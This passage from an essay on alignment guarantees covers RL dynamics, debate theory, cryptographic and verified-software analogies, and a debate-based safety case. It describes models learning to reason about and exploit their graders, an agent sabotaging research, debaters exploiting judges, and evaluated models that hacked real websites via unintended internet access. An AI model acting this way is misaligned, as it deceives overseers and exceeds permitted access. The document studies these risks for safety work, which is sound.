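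A simplified form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, shows how such a tendency spreads. If training multiplies the probability of each response by a weight w that averages 1, the average level of a trait s changes by

Δs̄ = Cov(w, s).

A trait becomes more common if it is correlated with reward, whether or not it causes the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small policy trained on one fixed reward function. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became less common.

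Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of attempts, and those attempts succeed 80% of the time while the others succeed 60% of the time. If each update multiplies an attempt's probability in proportion to its success rate, and the success rates stay the same, the share of attempts that reason about the grader rises to 12.9% after one update and 66% after ten.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, introduces a framework for measuring such pressures. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because a habit learned in one environment can carry over to others. If 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced by 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, it is reinforced by only 10, while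 a general strategy still benefits from all 10,000.

In the model's simulations, varied training favours reward-seeking only if thinking about the grader helps on average and this skill transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a system that reasons about reward, an assumption its author calls unrealistic. As a commenter noted, arithmetic generalizes well too, so varied training should also favour many harmless skills.

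If the hypothesis is right, developers face a second-best problem. They add variety so that a model can't succeed with narrow tricks, but that variety may encourage a broader strategy that is harder to detect.

### Why weak optimization is not a safeguard

None of this makes a poorly optimized system safe. When optimization is weak, much of a model's behaviour depends on its starting point and on accidents of training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that has to reach a piece of cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of training episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then went reliably towards that corner, and only later headed straight for the cheese. Stopping training early would have produced an agent with the wrong goal.

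More training doesn't settle every question about goals either. Agents often pursue unintended goals in unfamiliar environments, which is why Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training sequences in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. But this problem is a reason to choose the training tasks and the reward more carefully, and stopping training at an arbitrary point doesn't do that.

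Developers can also build a limit into the objective, and the limit then has a guarantee of its own. For the KL-regularized objective with a penalty of strength β and rewards between 0 and 1, the exact optimum makes no response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was at the start. Consequently,

average reward error after training ≤ e^(1/β) × average reward error before training.

This bound holds however the errors are distributed. If the average error is 0.01 and β = 1, the error after training is at most 0.027. With β = 0.1, the bound is about 220, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. A strong guarantee therefore requires a penalty that also prevents the model from improving much. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping training early.

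The limit also depends on how well the model is optimized. Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a catastrophic response. With β = 1, the exact optimum raises this to at most 2.7 in a million. A model that falls short of the optimum by 0.1 can give that response up to 1.3% of the time. Reducing the shortfall to 0.001 lowers the maximum to about 0.03%, so in this case a better approximation to the oracle does make the system safer.

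### When the two errors offset each other

If the reward is never wrong by more than η, and the optimizer comes within δ of the highest possible reward, the true value is within δ + 2η of the best. Reducing either error improves this guarantee. But η is the largest error anywhere, as in the bounds for value iteration, so for a learned reward model the bound may be too loose to be useful. In that case, the outcome depends on which responses the optimizer finds.

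The errors offset each other when a weak optimizer misses the responses that the reward model overrates but still finds good ones. In the best-of-n example, 50 samples usually include a good response and rarely include the trick. If the frequencies were reversed, with the trick in one response in ten and a good answer in one in 1,000, the chance of selecting a good answer would never exceed about 0.4%, however many responses were sampled. Weak search would miss most good answers and still find the trick, so the two errors would add up.

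Developers can find out which case applies by training or searching at several strengths and having people judge samples from each. If judged quality rises with the reward, a stronger optimizer is probably still useful. If the reward rises while quality falls, they need a better reward or less optimization. Developers should keep these judgements out of the training reward, since the model may otherwise learn to exploit them too.

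A good safety record may also depend on a weak optimizer. A developer who tested the best-of-n system with 50 samples would see useless responses about 5% of the time. If someone later increased the search to 1,000 samples without changing the reward model, that figure would rise to 63%.

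## How conditional proofs have fared in cryptography and verified software

Cryptographers always have to assume that attackers will get better at finding weaknesses after testing ends. Their proofs are also conditional, usually on some mathematical problem being hard. Debate theorists name cryptography as their model, and in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* they hope that debate protocols will do for training aligned AI what cryptographic protocols do for secure computer systems. Verified software, which comes with a computer-checked proof that it meets its specification, also has a long record.

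### A hash function in place of an oracle

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short, random-looking string, such as 256 binary digits. Anyone can compute it, and changing one letter of the message gives an unrelated string. Many digital signature schemes, which show who approved a message, use a hash function. These schemes are hard to prove secure because nobody knows how to prove much about real hash functions.

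Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, proposed a way around this:

1. Imagine an oracle that answers each new message with a completely random string, and gives the same answer if anyone sends that message again. Everyone can query it, including the attacker.
2. Prove the scheme secure in this imaginary world, called the random oracle model.
3. Build the scheme with a real hash function in place of the oracle.

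The proof becomes easier because an attacker can learn about the oracle only by querying it. Suppose the attacker needs a message that the oracle maps to one particular 256-bit string. Each new query succeeds with probability 2^−256, so the probability that any of 2^80 queries succeeds is at most 2^−176.

Most of these proofs are reductions. *The Random Oracle Model*, a short explanatory note, gives the example of full domain hash, a signature scheme. The proof turns any algorithm that forges signatures into one that inverts a function believed to be hard to invert. In the simplest version, the inverting algorithm must guess which of the forger's q queries will matter, so its chance of success is about 1/q times the forger's. A forger that always succeeds after 2^60 queries therefore gives only a 2^−60 chance of inverting the function. Engineers who want to rely on the proof must choose a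 key long enough that inverting the function is infeasible even with that small a chance of success.

### Schemes that fail with every real function

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi proved in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998) that a scheme proved secure in the random oracle model can have a structural flaw that makes it insecure with any real hash function. Many cryptographers had believed that such a proof ruled out structural flaws, so that any attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function, although Bellare and Rogaway had warned that it did not guarantee the security of the real scheme.

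The simplest example is a scheme built to fail with one known hash function f. When someone sends it a message m, the scheme queries the oracle on m and reveals its secret if the answer is f(m). With a random oracle, the 256-digit answer almost never equals f(m), so the scheme is secure. If engineers use f as the oracle, the answer always equals f(m), and anyone who sends a message learns the secret.

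Engineers could avoid this failure by picking the hash function at random from a large family after the designers have fixed the scheme, but the main theorem covers that case too. Its proof uses the fact that a real hash function has a short program, while a random function does not. Suppose the scheme treats each message as a program, runs it on itself, and reveals the scheme's secret if the result equals the oracle's answer for that message. In the ideal world, the attacker can't write the oracle's answer into the program, because any change to the program makes it a new message with a new random answer. An attacker in the real world can send the hash function's own program. The full proof also needs a fast way to check the computation, since the program may take longer to run than the scheme allows. Putnam's argument against computable predictors uses a similar trick.

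Canetti and colleagues call their schemes "unnatural", but the same trick works on practically any scheme without making it less secure in the random oracle model. The three disagreed about what followed and published separate conclusions. Canetti rejected the model as a bad abstraction, partly because an attacker might break the real scheme without solving the hard problem the proof relies on. Goldreich accepted it only as a sanity check that can rule out some bad designs. Halevi still preferred standards with proofs in the model to standards without them.

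### Natural schemes over three decades

Halevi considered several explanations for why the schemes in use had survived. Their survival might have been luck, attackers might not have found the flaws yet, or the schemes might share some protective feature that nobody had identified. Halevi thought undiscovered flaws would become a less likely explanation with every year without an attack.

Koblitz and Menezes (2015) argued in *The random oracle model* that there was no evidence that needing a random oracle in a proof indicated a real weakness. They also gave examples of protocols whose designers had avoided random oracles and introduced weaknesses that the originals didn't have. I think this is a good defence of the method in practice, because engineers have to choose among existing schemes, and a proof with fewer assumptions is of little use if the scheme itself is worse.

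In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a much more natural target: systems that let one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. In the interactive version, a verifier sends random challenges that a cheating prover can't predict. The Fiat–Shamir transformation replaces these challenges with hashes of the earlier messages, so the prover can write the whole proof alone. They showed that this is unsound with any real hash function for a class of natural, deployed protocols, as Fenzi (2026) describes in *How to prove more false statements*. The program can itself compute the hash function, so an attacker who chooses the program can make it predict the challenges, which would be impossible with a random oracle.

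Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the situations "still highly contrived", but noted that the result makes general security proofs for Fiat–Shamir impossible. Both points seem fair, because the attack uses an unusual program against ordinary protocols. The danger therefore depends on who chooses the program. Fenzi extended the attack to variants of two other proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, in which a program generates the statement to be proved. Fenzi also proved that a small change, deriving the first challenge from the generated statement instead of the program, repairs this weakness.

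Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published cryptographic constructions. In each case, the hard problem that the construction relied on stayed hard, but the construction used it badly. In one signature scheme, for example, two different messages had the same hash.

### Where verified software still had bugs

A software proof also depends on the specification, the tools that check the proof, and the unverified code around the program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with duplicated network messages, interrupted disk writes and false error reports.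 They also checked each system for bugs they had found in the others and for known bugs from unverified systems.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash could destroy data |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, IronFleet's tools reported that any program had passed |
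| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Distributed protocols | 0 | – |

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the problem with IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program to switch off its check for repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. The developers already knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include this requirement. Another bug was a crash in code generated from a verified function. The function ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory limits.

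Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol bugs in the verified systems for more than eight months and found none. In a sample of 555 bug reports from four unverified systems, 12 concerned the protocols. These results aren't directly comparable, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users. Still, the protocols are notoriously hard to implement, so the absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

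*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) found much the same thing in compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. The team built Csmith, which generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. Any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two major open-source compilers.

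Fonseca and colleagues count 11 of these bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a verified core. Six were in the unverified part that first processes the source code. Others arose because CompCert's model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. All the other compilers had bugs in the middle stage, which makes programs faster. Yang and colleagues found none in CompCert's middle stage, which is verified, after about six years of processor time. This result covers only the kinds of program that Csmith generated, which excluded, for example, those with floating-point arithmetic.

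More recent evidence is less reassuring about the verified parts. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of use of HACL\*, a cryptographic library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. Developers had twice found errors in its specifications, and users more often found bugs in its 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Bhargavan wrote in February that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of a newer library, libcrux. But *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), last revised in June, describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, including four in verified specifications and proofs. One is a wrong constant, which a proof checker can't detect if the specification contains the same error.

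### What alignment theorems have and lack

Because the assumptions were explicit, Fonseca and colleagues could build tests for the boundary around verified code, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Alignment theorems also tend to state their assumptions clearly, and researchers have formalized one of the main debate theorems in Lean. If verified software is a guide, the places to look for errors are the theorem's definitions and the training code and human procedures around it. The definitions in debate theory already have one known gap, much like the one in IronFleet's specification. They treat the right answer as whatever the human oracle's judgements imply, whether or not it is true.

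Public attempts to break theoretical guarantees are much less developed in alignment than in cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and that its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from the US standards process. Anyone can check whether a forged signature is valid, but a debate that reaches a false conclusion may look like any other unless someone already knows the answer. Alignment researchers could partly copy the cryptographers by publishing a fixed judge and a set of questions with known answers, then rewarding anyone who can make the wrong side win.

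Flaws in cryptographic proofs are harder to confirm than successful attacks. *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* (2026) points out that a crash can reveal a software bug, while judging a flaw in a proof takes expert reasoning. Flaws in alignment theorems are hard to confirm for the same reason, unless researchers formalize the theorems in a language like Lean.

Concrete numbers also helped in the HAWK case. According to *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026), the attack reduced the estimated security of one version from a target of 128 bits to at most 108. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so breaking this version takes at least a million times less work than intended, although it is still impractical. An asymptotic claim that attacks take exponential time could have stayed the same after this discovery.

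Many alignment bounds ignore constants, and those that include them can be far from practical. Doubly-efficient debate, for example, needs 20 million human answers to settle one dispute. Cryptographers can also widen their security margin by lengthening the key, since each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the user. Hiring more raters, by contrast, doesn't help with the mistakes they share.

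Alignment theorems have little history of use. The main theorems on debate with a human oracle date from 2023 and 2025, while HACL\* has been in use since 2017. Experience also accumulates more slowly because developers regularly replace or retrain their models, whereas a standard hash function stays the same for decades. A good record with one judge or debater may not apply to the next.

### Where the analogy fails

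The human oracle in debate is closer to a random oracle than to an ordinary hardness assumption. It may be true that nobody can factor large numbers quickly, and every failed attempt makes this a little more plausible. But we already know that no hash function is truly random and that no person always judges correctly. In both cases, the open question is whether the gap between the ideal and the real oracle matters for the scheme in use.

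The differences between a real hash function and a random one have rarely mattered, because natural schemes don't search for them. Canetti and colleagues had to build that search into their schemes. In debate, training can produce a similar search, because it rewards debaters for finding the judge's weaknesses. The defence that failures occur only in contrived schemes is therefore much weaker for debate, and for any method that optimizes a model against a learned reward.

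Attackers search for weaknesses in hash functions too, but cryptographers design these functions to resist attack and can replace one that fails. They moved away from MD5, a common choice in the 1990s, after researchers learned to produce different messages with the same hash. Nobody designed human judgement to withstand optimization, and there is no replacement if it fails. Developers can replace a trained judge model, but the new one may have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

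Goldreich's modest use of the random oracle model carries over best to alignment. If a debate protocol lets a liar win even when the judge is perfect, researchers can reject or repair it before they train anything. They did this with recursive debate after the discovery of obfuscated arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* presents oracle-relative proofs as evidence for choosing one training setup over another, but acknowledges that they don't guarantee the trained AI will behave as intended.

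## Using a guarantee in a safety case

Developers have to place an oracle-relative proof inside a safety case to use it as evidence about a particular system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe in a stated setting. Developers divide its main claim into smaller claims until each can be supported by evidence such as a test result, an expert's analysis or a proof. They also list defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence, and explain why these are not a concern.

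In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) do this for debate. They call their sketch the first to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its central evidence. The system and much of the evidence are hypothetical.

The system is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that developed it. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for about 12 hours (the equivalent of one or two weeks of human work), take out something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. The argument that it won't has four claims:

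1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the system is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

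### Reaching the equilibrium

The safety case needs an equilibrium that realistic debaters can play. Establishing this requires a proof that a suitable pair of debaters exists and that the estimator, Bob, needs at most polynomially more computing power than the prover, Alice. The published theorem on prover-estimator debate bounds Bob's size, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step. Buhl and colleagues leave open whether polynomial-time algorithms can construct the debaters.

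Training must also have converged. Developers can test this by checking that further training adds little reward and that the answers look reasonable. But training can converge to a point where no small change helps, even though a very different strategy would do much better.

The hardest step is to show that this point is close to a global equilibrium. The sketch has only weak evidence for this, namely that a computer can quickly find the equilibrium of a game small enough to list every strategy in a table. Debate between language models is far too large for that. A capable model might also influence its own training, so the optimization error need not be random. Buhl and colleagues want to rule this out with an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, but they don't yet know how to get one. They also claim that this kind of influence is the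 main way training could miss the global equilibrium, but they list no evidence for the claim and call it "mostly a hunch".

One suggested check is to keep Alice fixed and continue training Bob against her. If her reward falls a lot, the pair was not at an equilibrium. If it hardly falls, that is only moderate evidence of an equilibrium, because the extra training may also have missed Bob's winning reply.

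No combination of proof and experiment therefore supports the first claim yet, and the later claims depend on it. AISI's *Learning Theory* research agenda includes the question of whether some learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to an honest equilibrium, and AISI knows of no earlier work on it.

### From equilibrium to correct answers

Developers can't rely on comparing the agent's answers with the truth, because they need debate most for questions whose answers they can't check. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with M, a much longer process that develops every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every path. The judge is an AI model that simulates human judgement. M is too long to run in practice, but if debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and M's answers are mostly true, then debate's answers are mostly true.

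The comparison between debate and M is the best-supported part of the safety case, and a proof can support it. The protocol was still unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch, and the later theorem covers claims with stable arguments.

No theorem about debate can show that M's answers are true, since that depends on people and on the subject. Some truths may be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running. A more dangerous problem is that a false claim may look sound if a word changes meaning between subclaims. For example, an agent could call a method "robust" in one subclaim because it passed one test, then use "robust" in another to mean that it passes every test. Each judge sees only one subclaim and may accept it. Debate with cross-examination penalizes this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

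The judge can introduce errors if people are systematically wrong about the world or if the model is systematically wrong about how people judge. Developers can measure both kinds of error by running trial debates on questions with known answers. In subjects without known answers, they can look for familiar biases but may miss others. Results from existing experiments with human judges are too mixed to settle how reliable those judges are, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case to secure.

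They also leave blank the evidence box for stability, the condition that small errors in the subclaims don't change the conclusion. They think this gap affects usefulness more than safety, because the protocol returns no answer to an unstable question. But if most research questions are unstable, developers will be tempted to use a less cautious protocol.

### Keeping errors rare during use

The third claim relies on continued training. Developers use debate to evaluate every action the agent takes, and they update the model after every k actions. They then put the finished paper through several separate debates and use it only if it passes all of them.

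Suppose a false paper has a 10% chance of passing one debate. If the debates are independent, its chance of passing five is 0.001%. But if the paper contains a mistake that the judge always overlooks, it passes all five. Requiring five passes also rejects more sound papers, because a sound paper that passes each debate 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time.

A theorem supports continued training if the stakes are low. Let ρ be the most value that a single decision can destroy, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the system's total shortfall compared with an aligned system is at most of order

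ρk√T.

The table leaves out constant factors. Its last column gives the loss if every decision were as bad as possible.

| ρ | k | T | Bound | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 million | 1 billion |

The bound becomes vacuous when k reaches √T, as in the second row, so developers who plan a million decisions have to update the model much more often than once every thousand. ρ and the bound are both a million times larger in the third row than in the first. The bound is a tenth of the worst possible loss in both rows, but in the third a single decision can cause ten times the loss that the first row allows for the entire deployment, and retraining afterwards doesn't help if the harm is irreversible.

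Debate is not a perfect objective, since it leaves an error rate of ε′ even at equilibrium. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues therefore give a longer bound of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

If ε′ is 1%, the extra term adds only 10 to the bound of 100 in the first row. But it grows in proportion to T, and after 100 million decisions both terms are 1,000. Beyond that point the extra term is larger, and the average shortfall per decision levels off near ρε′ instead of tending to zero.

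This claim therefore rests on a regret theorem and a plan for continued training. Developers would still need evidence that they had set up the updates correctly, including for every copy of the model. AISI's agenda also treats keeping the error rate at ε during deployment as an open problem.

### Counting the harmful actions

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has the worst possible effect, as if a skilled adversary had chosen it. They then ask how many bad actions sabotage would require, a number they call Z, and whether the agent could take that many in one run.

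Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.001, and Z is 10. The agent then takes one bad action per run on average. If errors were independent, the chance of ten or more bad actions in a run would be roughly one in ten million. But the average is also one if one run in ten contains ten bad actions and the other nine contain none, and sabotage then succeeds in 10% of runs.

The 10% figure is the right one for a safety case that treats errors as adversarial. If errors aren't independent, reducing that figure to 0.1% requires an error rate of one in 100,000. A developer who multiplies small probabilities at this step assumes that errors are independent, which debate training doesn't guarantee.

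Evidence for Z has to come from threat modelling, in which experts work out how an attack could proceed. The sketch only describes what this evidence should look like. Z may also fall as the system becomes more capable. True but misleading statements could add up to sabotage over several papers without any single debate catching them. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent this, but if errors can build up over ten runs, the expected number of bad actions in the example reaches 10.

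The third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings, where one bad action can be unacceptable. Buhl and colleagues hope to apply debate to several candidate actions before the system carries one out, but they say they are far from confident that this will work.

### How much confidence a proof adds

Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the four claims and treats them as independent. The chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Proving one of them raises that chance only to 0.9³, or about 0.73.

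The gain is smaller still if the theorem covers only part of a claim. For example, the reviewer's 90% for the second claim might come from 97% confidence that debate matches M and 93% confidence that M is right. Proving that debate matches M then raises the total from 0.66 to 0.68.

Which claim is weakest matters more. If confidence in the first claim is only 30%, the total is 0.22. Proving one of the other claims raises the total to 0.24, while evidence that doubles confidence in the first claim to 60% raises it to 0.44. A modest experiment on convergence could therefore raise the total more than another exact theorem about equilibria.

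The four claims are probably not independent, because a single cause, such as a badly misaligned model, could make several of them fail together. If we know only that each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Proving one of them raises the bottom of that range to 70% but leaves the top at 90%, so the proof may not raise that chance at all.

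These figures measure confidence in the argument, and a system can be safe even if the argument for it fails. If the reviewer thinks the system would still be safe in 80% of such cases, the chance that it is safe is 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.8, or about 93%. A second argument also helps, and Buhl and colleagues suggest combining debate theory with tests of behaviour or studies of the model's internal workings. If two independent arguments each have a 66% chance of being sound, there is an 88% chance that at least one is. The second argument adds much less if both depend on the same flawed judge.

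### What developers rely on now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this type about real models. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, none of which is about regret, convergence or an equilibrium. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that known misalignment should cause little harm and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most of the rest.

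For the claim that the models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, Anthropic gives four grounds:

- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour
- the particular training that these models received
- the results of its alignment assessment

Anthropic says each ground makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the grounds can support "very unlikely", but only if they don't share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which the report lists among its limitations, is that a model may recognize when someone is testing it.

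In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts many of Anthropic's conclusions but finds several of its arguments weak. In one set of evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in a later review, so thezvi doubts that monitoring would reliably catch serious misbehaviour. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

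Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but criticized the evidence. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions by deployed models as "very low, but not fully negligible". In its 2025 review, the evaluation group METR agreed, citing experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. METR (2026) also agreed that the risk was very low for the later Opus 4.6, but it called several subclaims weak and relied partly on weeks of deployment without a major incident.

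Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review but made no redactions.

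Limited capability is a reasonable ground for confidence today, but it will not last if models keep improving. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how quickly such a ground can weaken for a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. The review agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but judged that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

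A clean record is also limited evidence of safety. If a million independent tasks pass without an incident, we can be 95% confident that the true incident rate is below about three in a million. Confirming a rate below one in ten million, the level needed for a safe run of 100,000 rounds, would take about 30 million tasks without an incident. These calculations assume that future tasks resemble past ones and that someone would notice an incident.

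### Future assurance or a guide to design?

The case for using theory as assurance is that, if a theorem's assumptions hold, its conclusion doesn't depend on the model being weak or on testers having tried the right inputs. AISI argues that a theory of training could let developers predict harmful tendencies and intervene before they occur, while an evaluation of the finished model comes too late to steer its training.

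Anyone can also check a published proof, but outsiders often can't check a developer's evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. A proof would solve only part of this problem, because the evidence that a particular model meets the proof's assumptions would probably be confidential too.

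The case for treating theory only as a guide to design is that nobody can yet say how far a trained model is from meeting the theorem's conditions. Without knowing that distance, a reviewer can't use the theorem to estimate the probability of harm. The distance may also change whenever developers retrain the model. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before they can rely on alignment arguments.

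At present, the case for using a guarantee to guide design is stronger than the case for using it as assurance, because part of each of the four claims has no evidence or needs evidence that nobody has collected. But guiding design can be part of assurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for justifying a system after its development, whereas established safety-critical industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. On that view, a theorem is already useful if it leads developers to measure stability or the judge's errors before they train the agent. It could do more if researchers proved a convergence theorem for the training methods that developers use.

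### An audit of one theorem

The form below applies the ten opening questions to the theorem on prover-estimator debate, used as evidence for the research agent in the sketch. Here ε is the theorem's own error parameter, and the theorem bounds Alice's share of wrong answers below 5ε. The numbers for a particular argument again assume five levels and a stability constant of 3.

| Question | Finding | Evidence to collect |
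|---|---|---|
| 1. What are the oracle, comparator and loss? | The oracle is human judgement of the smallest subclaims, the comparator is the full process M, and the loss is the share of wrong answers. The bound is vacuous from ε = 0.2. | A target error rate, fixed before training |
| 2. How does oracle error enter? | Bob can be wrong by 0.9 about the main claim and leave a difference of only 0.0037 for people to detect. | Judges' error rate on the smallest subclaims |
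| 3. Does the guarantee survive a small error? | Random errors average out over many debates, but errors that judges share can reverse the result. | Answers from judges with different backgrounds |
| 4. Can anyone build the oracle? | Partly. People can judge small questions imperfectly. Bob is a further obstacle, because the proof constructs him with an algorithm that nobody can run. | Accuracy of the simulated judge and of a trained Bob on questions with known answers |
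| 5. Do the assumptions and measurements fit? | Unknown. The evidence box for stability is blank, and experiments with simpler forms of debate gave mixed results. | Share of real research questions that have stable arguments |
| 6. Would a low error rate mean safe behaviour? | Only if serious harm takes many bad actions. | A tested estimate of Z, without assuming independent errors |
| 7. Is the model an approximation or an idealization? | An idealization so far. Neither debater may be able to gain more than about 0.000014 by switching policy. | Extra reward that each debater gains from further training against a fixed opponent |
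| 8. Does each step towards the ideal help? | Not necessarily. Stronger debaters may learn to exploit the judge. | Judge's accuracy on fresh debates at several stages of training |
| 9. What is its record? | Short. The proof dates from 2025, and the researchers had to repair an error in an earlier version. | A computer-checked proof and public attempts to make the wrong side win |
| 10. How much can rest on it? | Part of the second claim, and a little of the first. | Separate evidence for convergence, continued training and the harm that errors can do |
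| **Decision** | Use the theorem to choose the rules of debate, but do not lower the estimated risk of a deployed agent because of it. | Repeat the audit after each major change to the model, judge or setting |
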